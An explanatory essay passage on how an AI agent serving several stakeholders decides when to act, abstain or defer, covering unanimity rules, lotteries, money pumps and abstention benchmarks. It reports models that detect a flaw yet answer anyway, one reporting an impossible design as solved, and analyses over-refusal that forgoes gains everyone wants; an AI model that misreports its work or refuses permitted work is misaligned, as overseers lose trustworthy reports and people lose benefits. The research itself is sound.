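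The chance of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the average of the s lowest probabilities for each output, summed over all possible outputs. Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities, so it is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no outputs in common. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, and the chance of abstaining is at most about 0.35 after ten rounds and 0.005 after fifty. Extra rounds also weaken the safety guarantee, which limits the chance of an unsafe output to R times the average risk of the s safest models.

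The team tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources. Two were ordinary samples from the same image generator, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. The method abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. It never returned an image with a hidden number, whereas picking a source at random would do so a third of the time.

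With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the two safe sources overlapped completely and the third always produced its own doctored image, which made that image easy to spot. Kalai and colleagues warn that separately trained language models may hardly overlap on long answers, in which case the method would almost always abstain. Overlap is much more likely when there are few possible answers, as in the choice between acting and deferring, which has only two.

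The method is a poor guide to disagreements between people because it assumes that a minority of the models may be compromised. With three models and s at 2, a low probability from one model can't block an output that the other two rate as likely. The equivalent for weightings would be the supermajority test that let B and C discard A's results. But an evaluation that favours A isn't faulty just because the others disagree with it.

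### Unanimous and wrong

High coverage doesn't help if the agreement is mistaken. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debate multiple-choice questions in eight subjects, each with up to ten possible answers. Each model gave a probability for every answer, then received a summary of the others' reasoning and could revise its probabilities, for four rounds in all.

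By the last round of debate, the models were unanimous on 4,020 of 4,158 questions, or 97%. About one in seven of those answers (586) were wrong. Debate produced many of these errors. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of them they ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues' alternative, conformal social choice, averages the models' probabilities and keeps every answer whose average is above a threshold. They set the threshold using a separate batch of questions, so that in any given round the remaining answers include the right one about 95% of the time. The system gives the answer if only one remains and passes the remaining answers to a human if there are several. The table compares this method with stopping as soon as the models agree. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers itself, which Wang and colleagues call the singleton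 rate. Accuracy is the share of correct answers among the questions each method settled before the final round.

| Subject | Coverage, conformal | Accuracy, conformal | Accuracy, stopping at agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98.2% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Physics | 87.2% | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Engineering | 52.6% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Law | 6.2% | 90.0% | 67.9% |

Across all eight subjects, the conformal method answered about 63% of the questions. Applied to the final round, it would have sent 82% of the unanimous errors to a human, along with 32% of the unanimous answers that were right. A much simpler rule, which acts only if the top answer's average probability is at least 0.95, caught 79% of the errors and held back 27% of the right answers. The conformal method's advantage is its guarantee, but that covers only the set of answers kept in a round chosen in advance, not the accuracy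 of the answers the system gives without a human. The figure for law comes from only about 30 questions.

With the same models and the same target, coverage ranged from 6% in one subject to 98% in another, so a single coverage figure would be of little use to a designer. Coverage might differ as much between computing queues and staff disputes for an AI that managed both.

The laboratory could use this kind of calibration for forecasts, such as whether the night's jobs will finish on time, because it can check old forecasts against what happened. It has no known correct answers for how much weight C's interests deserve. The unanimous errors are still a relevant warning, because admissible evaluations can all agree on an action and be wrong if they share a bad forecast or all leave out the technician who has to come in at three in the morning.

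### Sorting projects by how far the weights matter

Robust portfolio modelling uses a range of weightings to help organisations choose which projects to fund. Juuso Liesiö, Pekka Mild and Ahti Salo introduced it in 2007 and illustrated it with real data on road-paving projects. The weights apply to criteria such as cost or safety rather than to people, but the mathematics is the same. The method keeps an affordable portfolio unless another affordable one beats it under every admissible weighting. It then classes a project as core if it is in all of the remaining portfolios, exterior if it is in none, and borderline if it is in only some.

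Suppose the laboratory can afford two of four purchases that cost the same, and that each researcher's weight must again be at least 0.2.

| Purchase | Gains for A, B, C | Value at the A, B and C corners | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | core |
| Memory | 6, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 2 | borderline |
| Network | 1, 6, 1 | 2, 4, 2 | borderline |
| Printer | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | exterior |

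The server and the memory together are worth 9, 7 and 7 at the three corners, and the server and the network are worth 7, 9 and 7. Neither pair beats the other at all three corners, but the first beats each of the remaining four pairs at all three. The researchers can therefore buy the server and reject the printer now, and they only have to choose between the memory and the network. Agreeing later on a narrower range of weights can't reverse the first two decisions, because narrowing only removes portfolios from the undominated list.

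A yes-or-no test of coverage would count the portfolio choice as one deferred decision, even though the range of weights has settled two of the four purchases. The sorting is also at least as cautious as the unanimity rule in what it accepts. If the laboratory may leave money unspent, a core project can't have negative value under any admissible weighting, because the best portfolio under that weighting would then leave it out. But a project can beat buying nothing under every weighting without being core, as the printer does. An AI that applied the unanimity rule to each purchase separately could therefore buy the printer and have too little money left for both the server and the memory.

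## Whether judging one action at a time loses gains that everyone wants

Judging actions separately can lead an agent to buy the wrong things, like the printer, and it can also make an agent refuse too much. Suppose the laboratory's agent can run schedule Z tonight, which gives A, B and C gains of −6, 9 and 3, and schedule M tomorrow, which gives them 9, −6 and 3. Each researcher's weight must again be at least 0.2. Z fails when A has the largest allowed weight, and M fails when B does, so the agent refuses both. But if gains on different nights add up, the two schedules together would give the researchers 3, 3 and 6.

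| Choice | Gains for A, B, C | Value at A's corner | Value at B's corner | Value at C's corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z alone | −6, 9, 3 | −1.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| M alone | 9, −6, 3 | 4.8 | −1.2 | 2.4 |
| Both | 3, 3, 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| A coin toss between them | 1.5, 1.5, 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

When gains add up and two schedules don't compete for the same resources, the pair is worth the sum of its parts under any one weighting. If both schedules pass the test, so does the pair. The pair can also pass when each schedule fails alone, as long as they fail under different weightings. So in these cases, judging the schedules separately can only make the agent too cautious.

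Over many decisions, the forgone gains can be large. Suppose the agent is offered a change every night that gives one researcher 9 points, gives another 3 and takes 6 from the third, with the roles assigned at random. The agent refuses every time. If it had accepted every time, each researcher would have gained 2 points a night on average. Over 300 nights, that is an expected 600 points each, with a standard deviation of about 107, so all three would almost certainly have gained substantially.

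### Judging whole plans

An agent that applied the test to whole plans would accept Z and M together. It would have more options to search, since twenty yes-or-no changes can be combined in over a million ways. After running Z, it would also have to treat M as the second half of a plan that has already passed. M on its own still takes 6 points from B and fails the test, so an agent that judged it separately at that point would refuse it and leave A 6 points down.

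Events can also interrupt a plan. If M goes ahead with probability q, the plan is worth −1.2 + 4.8q at A's corner, so it passes when q is above 0.25, but A expects to gain only when q is above two thirds. When q is 0.5, the agent would run Z tonight although A expects to lose 1.5 points overall. A cautious designer could run the schedules in the same night, or require each person to gain after allowing for the chance of interruption.

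Plans also give whoever puts them together the power to favour one person at another's expense. Suppose someone attaches to schedule X a change that takes 4 points from A and gives 5 to B. The change fails on its own, because it is worth −1.4 at A's corner. But X gives the researchers 6, 2 and 1, so with the change attached they gain 2, 7 and 1. A's gain from X more than covers the loss, and everyone is still better off than under the existing queue. The agent can check whether dropping part of a plan would improve it under every weighting, but this change passes that check because B benefits from it.

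### Compensating the losers

The agent could run Z without waiting for M if B gave some machine time to A. If A gains as much from a transfer as B loses, moving 7 points leaves the researchers with gains of 1, 2 and 3. With a minimum weight of 0.2, Z passes after any transfer of more than 3 points, even if it does not fully compensate A.

Transfers often lose value. B's spare hours, for example, might come when A has little to run. If half the value were lost, B and C would have to give up 12 points between them to bring Z's value at A's corner up to zero. That is everything they gain from Z, so no compensation would work.

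If nothing is lost in transfer, the winners can fully compensate the losers whenever the total gain is positive. The unanimity rule would then approve the same changes as an equally weighted sum, but it would also require the winners to compensate the losers. An agent that approved Z because B *could* compensate A, without making B do so, would just be applying the equally weighted sum.

Compensation also rewards people for giving up advantages they may not deserve. In the earlier example, where the queue favoured C, a new schedule gave A and B 50 points each and took 40 from C. If A and B gave C 41 points, all three would gain, and the agent could make the change even if every weighting were admissible. But A and B might reasonably object to compensating C for a position C got by accident or favouritism.

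### Finding a lottery that everyone accepts

If there is only one night and nothing to transfer, the agent can toss a coin between Z and M. Each researcher then expects to gain, so the toss passes under every admissible weighting. The expected gains are half those from running both schedules, and either A or B will end up 6 points worse off. If the coin picks Z, A will want the agent to reconsider, and Z would fail a new test. So the agent has to apply its test before the toss and then accept the result.

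Choo and colleagues study how to find such a lottery without knowing anyone's utilities. In their model, stakeholder i assigns each option j a utility between 0 and 1 and has a minimum standard τᵢ. A lottery chooses option j with probability xⱼ, and the stakeholder accepts it if

Σⱼ xⱼuᵢ(j) ≥ τᵢ.

The system has no access to the utilities or the standards. It can only propose a lottery to a stakeholder and get a yes or a no. It never weighs one person's gain against another's, so each stakeholder has a veto. The example has three stakeholders and three options.

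| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Value of the lottery (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders, but all three stakeholders accept the lottery that picks option 1 with probability 0.25, option 2 with 0.60 and option 3 with 0.15.

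To learn one stakeholder's limit, the system first asks about each option by itself. It then mixes an option the stakeholder rejects with one they accept. As the share of the accepted option rises, the answer changes from no to yes exactly once, and the system finds that point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Stakeholder 3, for instance, rejects option 1 and accepts option 3, and starts to accept a mixture of the two when the probability of option 3 reaches one eighth. If all the utilities and minimums are multiples of 0.1, eight questions identify this point exactly. With three options, two such points determine the whole limit, so learning it takes 19 questions (3 + 2 × 8).

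The algorithm avoids learning a limit until somebody objects. It starts with a lottery that meets every limit it knows and asks the remaining stakeholders about it one by one. When someone says no, it learns that person's limit, finds a lottery that meets all the limits it now knows, and starts asking again. Choo and colleagues break ties by giving option 1 as much probability as possible, then option 2. In the example, the algorithm goes through these steps:

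1. It proposes option 1 for certain. Stakeholder 1 accepts and stakeholder 2 objects, so it learns stakeholder 2's limit.
2. It proposes (0.375, 0.625, 0). Stakeholder 1 accepts and stakeholder 3 objects, so it learns stakeholder 3's limit.
3. It proposes about (0.297, 0.578, 0.125). Stakeholder 1 accepts, and the search is over.

This takes 43 questions, compared with 57 to learn all three limits, and the algorithm never learns stakeholder 1's limit. But its answer leaves stakeholders 2 and 3 exactly at their minimums, while stakeholder 1 gets about 0.67 against a minimum of 0.6. The tie-breaking rule produces this split, so whoever numbers the options influences who gets the surplus. As with Alice and Bob's $100, finding an option everyone accepts doesn't settle how to share the gains.

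With n stakeholders, m options and utilities that are multiples of ε, the number of questions grows no faster than n² + nm log(1/ε). The n² term comes from checking each new proposal with the people whose limits are still unknown. A randomised version learns the limits of a small sample, proposes a lottery to everyone, and doubles the weight of each objector in the next draw. At most m people's limits are needed to settle the outcome, and the doubling soon brings them into the sample. On average, the number of questions grows no faster than

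nm log n + min(n, m³ log n) × m log(1/ε).

With three options and a million stakeholders, the constants in the proof imply that the system learns at most about 6,000 limits on average. But the proof also allows about 95 rounds of asking all million people, more than the 19 questions it takes to learn one person's limit in the example. The 6,000 and the 95 are upper bounds, and the real numbers may be far lower, but the proof does not guarantee a saving in total questions for a case like this.

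There is also a floor on the cost. In the worst case, any method that is always correct needs a number of questions of at least the order of

(n − min(n, m)) + (min(n, m) − 1) log(1/ε).

The agent also has to ask every stakeholder at least once before approving a lottery, because anyone it skipped might reject everything. It may find the important limits sooner if it starts with the people who objected last month, and it will still get the right answer if that guess is wrong.

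When no acceptable lottery exists, the algorithm can prove it by identifying a group of at most m stakeholders whose limits no lottery can meet together. Suppose there are two options, and one person insists that option 1 have a probability of at least 0.6 while another insists on the same for option 2. Those two limits are the proof. Choo and colleagues suggest using such a result to change the available options instead of searching longer for a compromise. The laboratory's agent could tell the head of the lab which two demands conflict and ask for another machine or a new schedule. This is much more useful than reporting that the researchers disagree, although the people named may be pressured to give way.

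Once the limits are known, linear programming, a standard method, can quickly find a lottery that everyone accepts. If the aim is instead to satisfy as many people as possible, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently.

The model fits repeated decisions better than one-off ones. Choo and colleagues give the example of sending 90% of a service's traffic to a strong but risky model and 10% to a safer one. Over thousands of requests, each stakeholder gets something close to the average, but a researcher whose only job depends on one coin toss does not. The model also assumes that people answer consistently, and it leaves aside any incentive to lie. Because the answers are only yes or no, the laboratory cannot learn from them how much anyone gains, or whether Y's benefits to A and B outweigh C's loss at a minimum weight of 0.2.

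### Swaps that end in a loss

Offers may also arrive one after another, as when the agent swapped X for Y and then Y for a version of X that gave everyone 0.1 less. Philosophers call such a series a money pump, because a trader could profit from each round. Many see this as a reason to think a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options. Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments are not theorems because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

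In this case, the agent's preferences permit the swaps but do not require them. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) distinguishes money pumps that an agent's preferences force it to accept from those they only allow. He proves that the forcing kind cannot exploit an agent whose preferences contain no cycles, even if the agent doesn't look ahead.

Whether the unanimity rule allows the swaps depends on the default. If the default is always the original queue, X, Y and the worse version of X all pass, so the agent may keep swapping. Everyone loses 0.1 on each round trip. After 21 trips, X's value at C's corner has fallen from 2.2 to 0.1. The schedule still passes the test against the queue, but C, who gained 1 point under the original X, is now 1.1 points worse off than under the queue.

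Bewley's inertia prevents this by making the current schedule the new default. An agent that has X therefore refuses to switch to Y, so the series never starts.

The drawback is that the outcome depends on the order of proposals. The agent adopts whichever of X and Y is proposed first and later refuses the other. A and B do better under Y and C does better under X, so whoever controls the order can choose between X and Y without changing anybody's weight.

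An agent with inertia can also miss a certain gain. Suppose it starts with the worse version of X and can get X only by first swapping for Y. It refuses the first swap, so it never reaches X, which is better for everyone than what it has. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* makes the general point that an agent can avoid money pumps and still miss certain gains.

### Why not settle on one weighting?

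Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that a system with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. They model the system as a group of subagents, each with complete preferences and a veto. In their example, John and David must share a pizza and change the topping only when both prefer the new one.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
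| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom. They can do better by agreeing in advance that each will sometimes give up a veto.

How often each should give way depends on the offers they expect. Suppose that on ten evenings they have mushroom and can change to anchovy, and on thirty evenings they have anchovy and can change to pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, John's total utility is 50 and David's is 100. If both drop them, John gets 100 but David gets only 90. If John always accepts anchovy and David accepts pepperoni a third of the time, at random, they still have anchovy on thirty evenings, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on the other ten. John then gets 60 and David 110. The contract, like running both Z and M, combines changes that somebody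 would veto into something both people want.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system has no reason to change itself further only if it acts as though it had one utility function. Their argument requires one option to be better than another and a third to be incomparable to both, as with X, its worse version and Y. They acknowledge a weakness in the argument, which is that John and David ignore the future when they consider each offer, yet plan for it when they sign the contract. They also note that if John and David expect different offers, they may not find a contract that appeals to both, and bargaining can break down.

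Petersen argues that an agent can avoid waste without completing its preferences. Under his rule, dynamic strong maximality, the agent compares whole plans and rules out any that is worse than another available plan. It also remembers plans that it could have followed earlier. An agent that has swapped X for Y may not then accept the worse version of X, because X was available at the start. An agent that starts with the worse version and knows that both swaps will be offered may not keep it, because a plan that ends with X is better. In both cases the agent can still end with either X or Y, so it avoids the loss without deciding which is better.

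The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that what the agent could have chosen earlier should not matter now. When it is choosing between Y and the worse version of X, X is no longer available, and neither remaining option is better than the other. This is a serious objection to a theory of what is rational for one person at one moment, but it is less serious for an AI acting on behalf of others. The laboratory can require its agent to record the schedules it has passed up, because all three researchers lose if it forgets them.

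It is harder to say whether an agent that keeps such records will end up acting on a single weighting anyway. Suppose only A and B use the queue for two weeks, and each must have a weight of at least 0.2. Each week, the agent must pick one of two schedules.

| Week | Schedule | Gain for A | Gain for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favours A | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | Favours B | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | Favours A | 10 | 8 |
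| 2 | Favours B | 5 | 10 |

All four schedules beat the default, and the two options in each week are incomparable. An agent that looks at one week at a time might favour A and then B, for a total of 15 each, when favouring B and then A would have given them 18 each. Petersen's rule forbids the plan worth 15 each. It permits the plan worth 18 each, the plan that always favours A (20 and 13) and the plan that always favours B (13 and 20). But if the agent makes the arbitrary choice to favour A in week 1, it has to favour A again in week 2, because switching to B would complete the forbidden plan.

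Petersen calls it *trammelling* when repeated choices use up an agent's freedom in this way. He argues that it doesn't happen when the agent can foresee its options, because the agent chose freely among the permitted plans at the start. Some trammelling can occur if unforeseen options appear, but he proves a limit on it. If the options are sorted into classes so that two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same class, the agent keeps a free choice between at least as many options as there are classes.

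In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth replies that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences, and that behaviour is what matters for his purposes. Petersen answers that one choice doesn't reveal a preference, since the agent might choose differently if it faced the same plans again. They also disagree about what a lack of preference means. Wentworth usually takes it to mean that the agent refuses to trade either option for the other, while in Petersen's theory the agent may choose either. They care about the question partly because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept being shut down.

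The two-week example supports a version of Wentworth's claim. The plan worth 18 to each is best when A's weight is between about 0.29 and 0.71, and the plan that always favours A is best when A's weight is higher. More generally, if an agent can use lotteries and picks a plan such that no other plan is better for every stakeholder, some weighting of the stakeholders makes that plan best. While following the plan, the agent will behave as if it had that weighting.

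But the agent does not need the weighting in advance, and next month it can pick a plan that fits a different one. It may then miss some gains from planning both months together. The pressure towards a single weighting therefore grows with the number of decisions the agent tries to optimise together. A designer can resist that pressure by accepting some waste. An agent that plans the queue a week at a time will miss some trades between weeks, but it will not commit B to a year of bad schedules because it happened to favour A in January. When the stakes are higher, the researchers or their head should choose among the surviving plans, since choosing a plan has the same effect as choosing a weighting.

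### When the agent would rather not know

New information can also make an action fail after it had passed. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) describes two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. To keep the numbers less extreme, suppose that each urn has at least one marble of each colour.

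The two urns average out however the marbles are divided, so the probability of black is exactly 0.5. The bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the agent accepts it. Suppose someone first tells the agent which urn the coin toss selected. That urn may hold from one to nine black marbles, so the probability of black ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. At 0.1, the bet is worth 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, so the agent refuses it, whichever urn was selected. An agent that looked ahead would pay any fee below 1 to avoid being told, because learning the urn would turn a gain of 1 into nothing.

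Statisticians call this widening of the probabilities *dilation*. Dilation can't cause the problem for someone with a single probability distribution. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such a person never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. For example, if the agent knew that one urn held only black marbles and the other only white, learning which urn the coin had picked would raise the bet's expected value from 1 to 1.5, because the agent could refuse the bet on the white urn.

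Dilation can make a forecaster's predictions much less accurate. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), an agent knows the probability of an event but not how a signal relates to it. Whatever signal it sees, the agent then treats every probability from 0 to 1 as possible. If it guards against the worst case, it predicts by tossing a coin. If the event's original probability was 0.95, the agent would be right half the time, instead of the 95% it would have achieved by ignoring the signal.

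Judging the whole plan helps here too. Before hearing about the urn, the agent can decide what it will do after each message.

| Plan | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Bet whichever urn it is | 1 | 1 |
| Bet only if it is the first urn | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Bet only if it is the second urn | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |

The plan to bet regardless of what the agent hears has the best worst case, and the agent loses nothing by listening. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, defines the worth of information this way, as the value of the best plan that may use it minus the value of the best action without it. The difference can't be negative, because a plan may also ignore the information.

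The agent can still act on some of what it hears. If the message might also say that nine of the urn's ten marbles are white, the best plan would include refusing the bet after that message. But the agent can't listen first and then test the bet afresh, because it would fail the test.

Bradley and Steele look for a solution that doesn't rely on such commitments. They assume that the agent will choose by the beliefs it has at the time, and they favour maximality, which lets the agent either bet or refuse after hearing about the urn. They prove that maximality never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows it. Under the unanimity rule, an agent that tests the bet after hearing about the urn has to refuse it. It can hear about the urn without losing the bet's value only if it approves the plan beforehand and then carries it out.

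## What happens when the AI defers

An agent that refuses the bet on the marbles gives up an expected gain of 1, but nothing gets worse while it waits. Other refusals lead to larger losses, and their size depends on how good the default is and how carefully the person who receives the question decides.

### Four possible defaults

The night's queue has an obvious default, but an agent in the middle of an operation may not have one. Suppose the agent is moving the laboratory's files to a new storage system. Halfway through, the new system starts to damage some of A's files. There are four candidates for the default:

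- **Doing nothing.** The agent sends no more commands, which leaves the files split between two systems and stops everyone's jobs.
- **Continuing the current policy.** The agent finishes the move as planned.
- **A fail-safe state.** The agent returns to a condition that engineers chose in advance as safe to stop in, here the old storage system.
- **Asking a human.** The agent pauses and does whatever the head of the laboratory orders.

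The agent finds another option, a partial move that transfers B's and C's files now and A's next week. Compared with the situation before the move began, this is worth −3 to A and 4 each to B and C. The table compares this option with each default, giving each researcher a weight of at least 0.2. The last row assumes that everyone loses 1 point by waiting and that the head is equally likely to order the agent to finish the move or to restore the old system.

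| Default | Default's value to A, B, C | Gain from the partial move | Worst value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10, −10, −10 | 7, 14, 14 | 9.8 | passes |
| Finish the move | −6, 6, 6 | 3, −2, −2 | −1.0 | fails |
| Restore the old system | 0, 0, 0 | −3, 4, 4 | −0.2 | fails |
| Ask the head | −4, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 | passes |

The researchers' interests and the admissible weightings are the same in every row, but the verdict changes. The two failures also have different causes, since the partial move leaves B and C worse off if the default is to finish, and A worse off if the default is to restore.

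The last row also shows a danger in treating the head's answer as the default. The agent has to predict that answer to put a value on asking. Here it predicts that everyone would prefer the partial move to waiting, so it makes the move without asking. If it had been certain the head would order it to finish, the partial move's worst value would have been exactly zero, and it would have had to ask. It is safer to define the default as a state of the equipment and treat asking the head as an addition to that state.

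### Does deferring need unanimous support too?

Deferring is itself an act, so it seems that every admissible evaluation should have to favour it too. Under that requirement, the agent could neither run schedule Z nor keep the existing queue. Z is worth −1.2, 4.8 and 2.4 more than the queue at the three corners, so keeping the queue is worth 1.2, −4.8 and −2.4 more than running Z. The same problem arises whenever evaluations disagree about whether an action is better than the default, because the value of the default over an action is the action's value with its sign reversed.

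Asking someone else whether to defer is also an act, so it has to pass the same test. It takes up that person's time, and an admissible weighting may rank it below acting at once. The unanimity rule avoids this regress only by exempting the default from the test, as Bewley's inertia assumption does, and the rule itself can't justify that exemption.

One answer is to fix the default by convention. Before the agent starts any operation of a given kind, the laboratory agrees on the state to return to if the agent can't go on. The regress ends there, because people have chosen the default and the agent never has to test it. The researchers also know what to expect. But nobody can foresee every situation, and restoring the old system is a bad default if the old disks have failed.

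The agent could instead choose the default whose lowest value across the weightings is highest. Among the three defaults that don't involve asking, the lowest values are −10 for doing nothing, −1.2 for finishing the move and 0 for restoring the old system, so it would restore. This method compares how well off people end up, rather than how much they gain, so it depends on where each person started. If A had begun the night 10 points better off than B and C, the lowest values would be −8, 4.8 and 2, and the agent would finish the move and damage A's files. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off may accept that, but the researchers agreed only on rough comparisons of gains. And if the agent may use worst-case reasoning to choose the default, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also use it to choose the action.

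A time limit suits defaults that get worse the longer they last. The default might stand for an hour before another rule takes over. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a similar limit based on blocked actions instead of time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automatic check blocks risky actions, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. If the later rule instead lets the agent act alone, people have a reason to stall. For example, if the agent would switch to equal weights after an hour, B could get schedule Z by keeping the head busy until then. Passing the question to a second person after the hour would remove that incentive.

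The agent can keep working while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models many agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available. An agent can submit a question, continue work that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The laboratory's agent could use the hour to find out which of A's files are damaged.

The most workable approach seems to be a convention that sets a default for each kind of operation, with a time limit where the default gets worse over time. People still have to choose each default, and their choice can favour some of them over others.

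### The people inaction harms

The strongest objection to deferring is that inaction also harms people. In the earlier example of a queue that favoured C, refusing the new schedule for thirty nights would deprive A and B of a combined 3,000 points so that C could keep 1,200. If the new schedule had come first, the rule would have kept that instead, because going back to the old queue is worth −20 at equal weights. The agent is therefore protecting whichever arrangement came first. A and B can fairly ask why a loss should count for less because the agent allowed it instead of causing it.

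A defender can reply that deferring keeps someone accountable. A and B can ask the head to explain the queue, complain to the head's superiors, or press for a different head. If the agent had picked a weighting by itself, the head could have blamed the software. The defender accepts that keeping the queue does harm, but holds that only someone who has to answer for the decision should end that harm at C's expense.

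That is a good reply only if the question reaches a person who can act on it. If the head ignores the agent's message, the queue stays in place, the head never has to defend it, and the agent's caution benefits C. The agent should therefore report who loses under the default and what they lose, and the laboratory should record an unanswered question as the head's decision to keep the queue. If the head also benefits from the queue, the question should go to someone else. The reply is weakest in an emergency, when waiting may do its harm before anyone can be held to account.

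### Conflicting values and missing facts

An agent may stop because its stakeholders' interests conflict or because it lacks a fact, and a human can contribute different things in each case. When a fact is missing, there is a right answer, and someone else may be more likely to know it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard condition for handing over such a decision:

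expected loss if the AI decides > expected loss if the human decides + cost of asking.

Suppose the agent has to predict whether the night's jobs will finish on time. It loses 10 points for a wrong prediction and 1 point for asking the head. Its own predictions are wrong 30% of the time, so its expected loss without asking is 3. If the head is wrong 10% of the time, asking lowers the expected loss to 2, and the agent should defer. If the head is wrong 25% of the time, asking raises it to 3.5, and the agent should use its own prediction. An unsure agent should therefore defer only if the human knows more or can find out more. Otherwise it does better to search the records, wait for evidence, or abstain if nothing depends on an answer.

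The condition doesn't work when values conflict, because A and B disagree about what counts as a loss. Tanwisuth describes a system that abstains because of such conflicts even when there is no uncertainty about the world. The draft argues that abstaining preserves the option of acting later. This is true of the queue until the jobs start, but not of a half-finished move between storage systems.

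In such a conflict, the head helps more by having authority than by judging accurately. The head can decide whose work comes first this week, and can do things the agent may not be allowed to do, such as buying more machine time or getting B to compensate A. But the agent may learn little from the decision about the next case. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person who has to choose between incomparable options may choose differently another time, and will then look irrational to a robot that learns from those choices. If the head picks Z once, the agent shouldn't conclude that B's interests deserve more weight the next time.

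Many questions fall between the two, because the missing fact is what someone wants. In a post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic distinguishes information an agent can find by research from questions of preference that only the user can settle. An agent that asks such a question is seeking clarification rather than deferring, since it still makes the decision once it has the answer.

Schedule Y can raise both problems on the same night. If the agent asks the head a single question about Y, the head may answer the part about running times and overlook whether C should have to bear a loss.

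### Can language models tell when to stop?

An agent can defer only if it notices that it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not have answered outright. Some lacked a necessary fact, such as the weight of a dog that needed medicine. Others had a false premise or depended on personal opinion. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than their counterparts without it.

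Those models are now old, but later research found a similar weakness and helped explain it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. Further training raised one model's rate from 21.1% to 63.6%, but the trained model detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so it answered despite detecting the problem in at least 14%. They largely closed this gap by training models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models can detect that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so.

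The newest models do much better on at least one test. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked 12 models for engineering calculations on designs, some of which were impossible, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. The table shows results for five of the models on the main set of designs. A false alarm is a sound design that the model rejected.

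| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 of 20 | 10 of 18 | 18 of 38 |

Opus 5 could calculate the limits precisely, but in some replies it stated that the load was too high and still reported the problem as solved. When Yang and Wang gave it new designs and asked only whether each was feasible, it rejected every impossible one, including those it accepted when asked for a full answer. An agent should therefore decide whether to defer in a separate step, before it plans the action.

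Accuracy and restraint are also separate abilities in tests of factual knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of answers right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so about 22% of its answers are wrong. When it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one about two thirds of the time, while Gemini 4 Argon did so 4% of the time. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on people's own devices abstained on only 30.9% of 110 questions with false premises.

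Most of these tests concern facts. An agent that already has a table of everyone's gains can find a conflict of interests by arithmetic. It needs judgement when it draws up the table, to notice that it has left out the technician or doesn't know what C wants.

### How often agents ask

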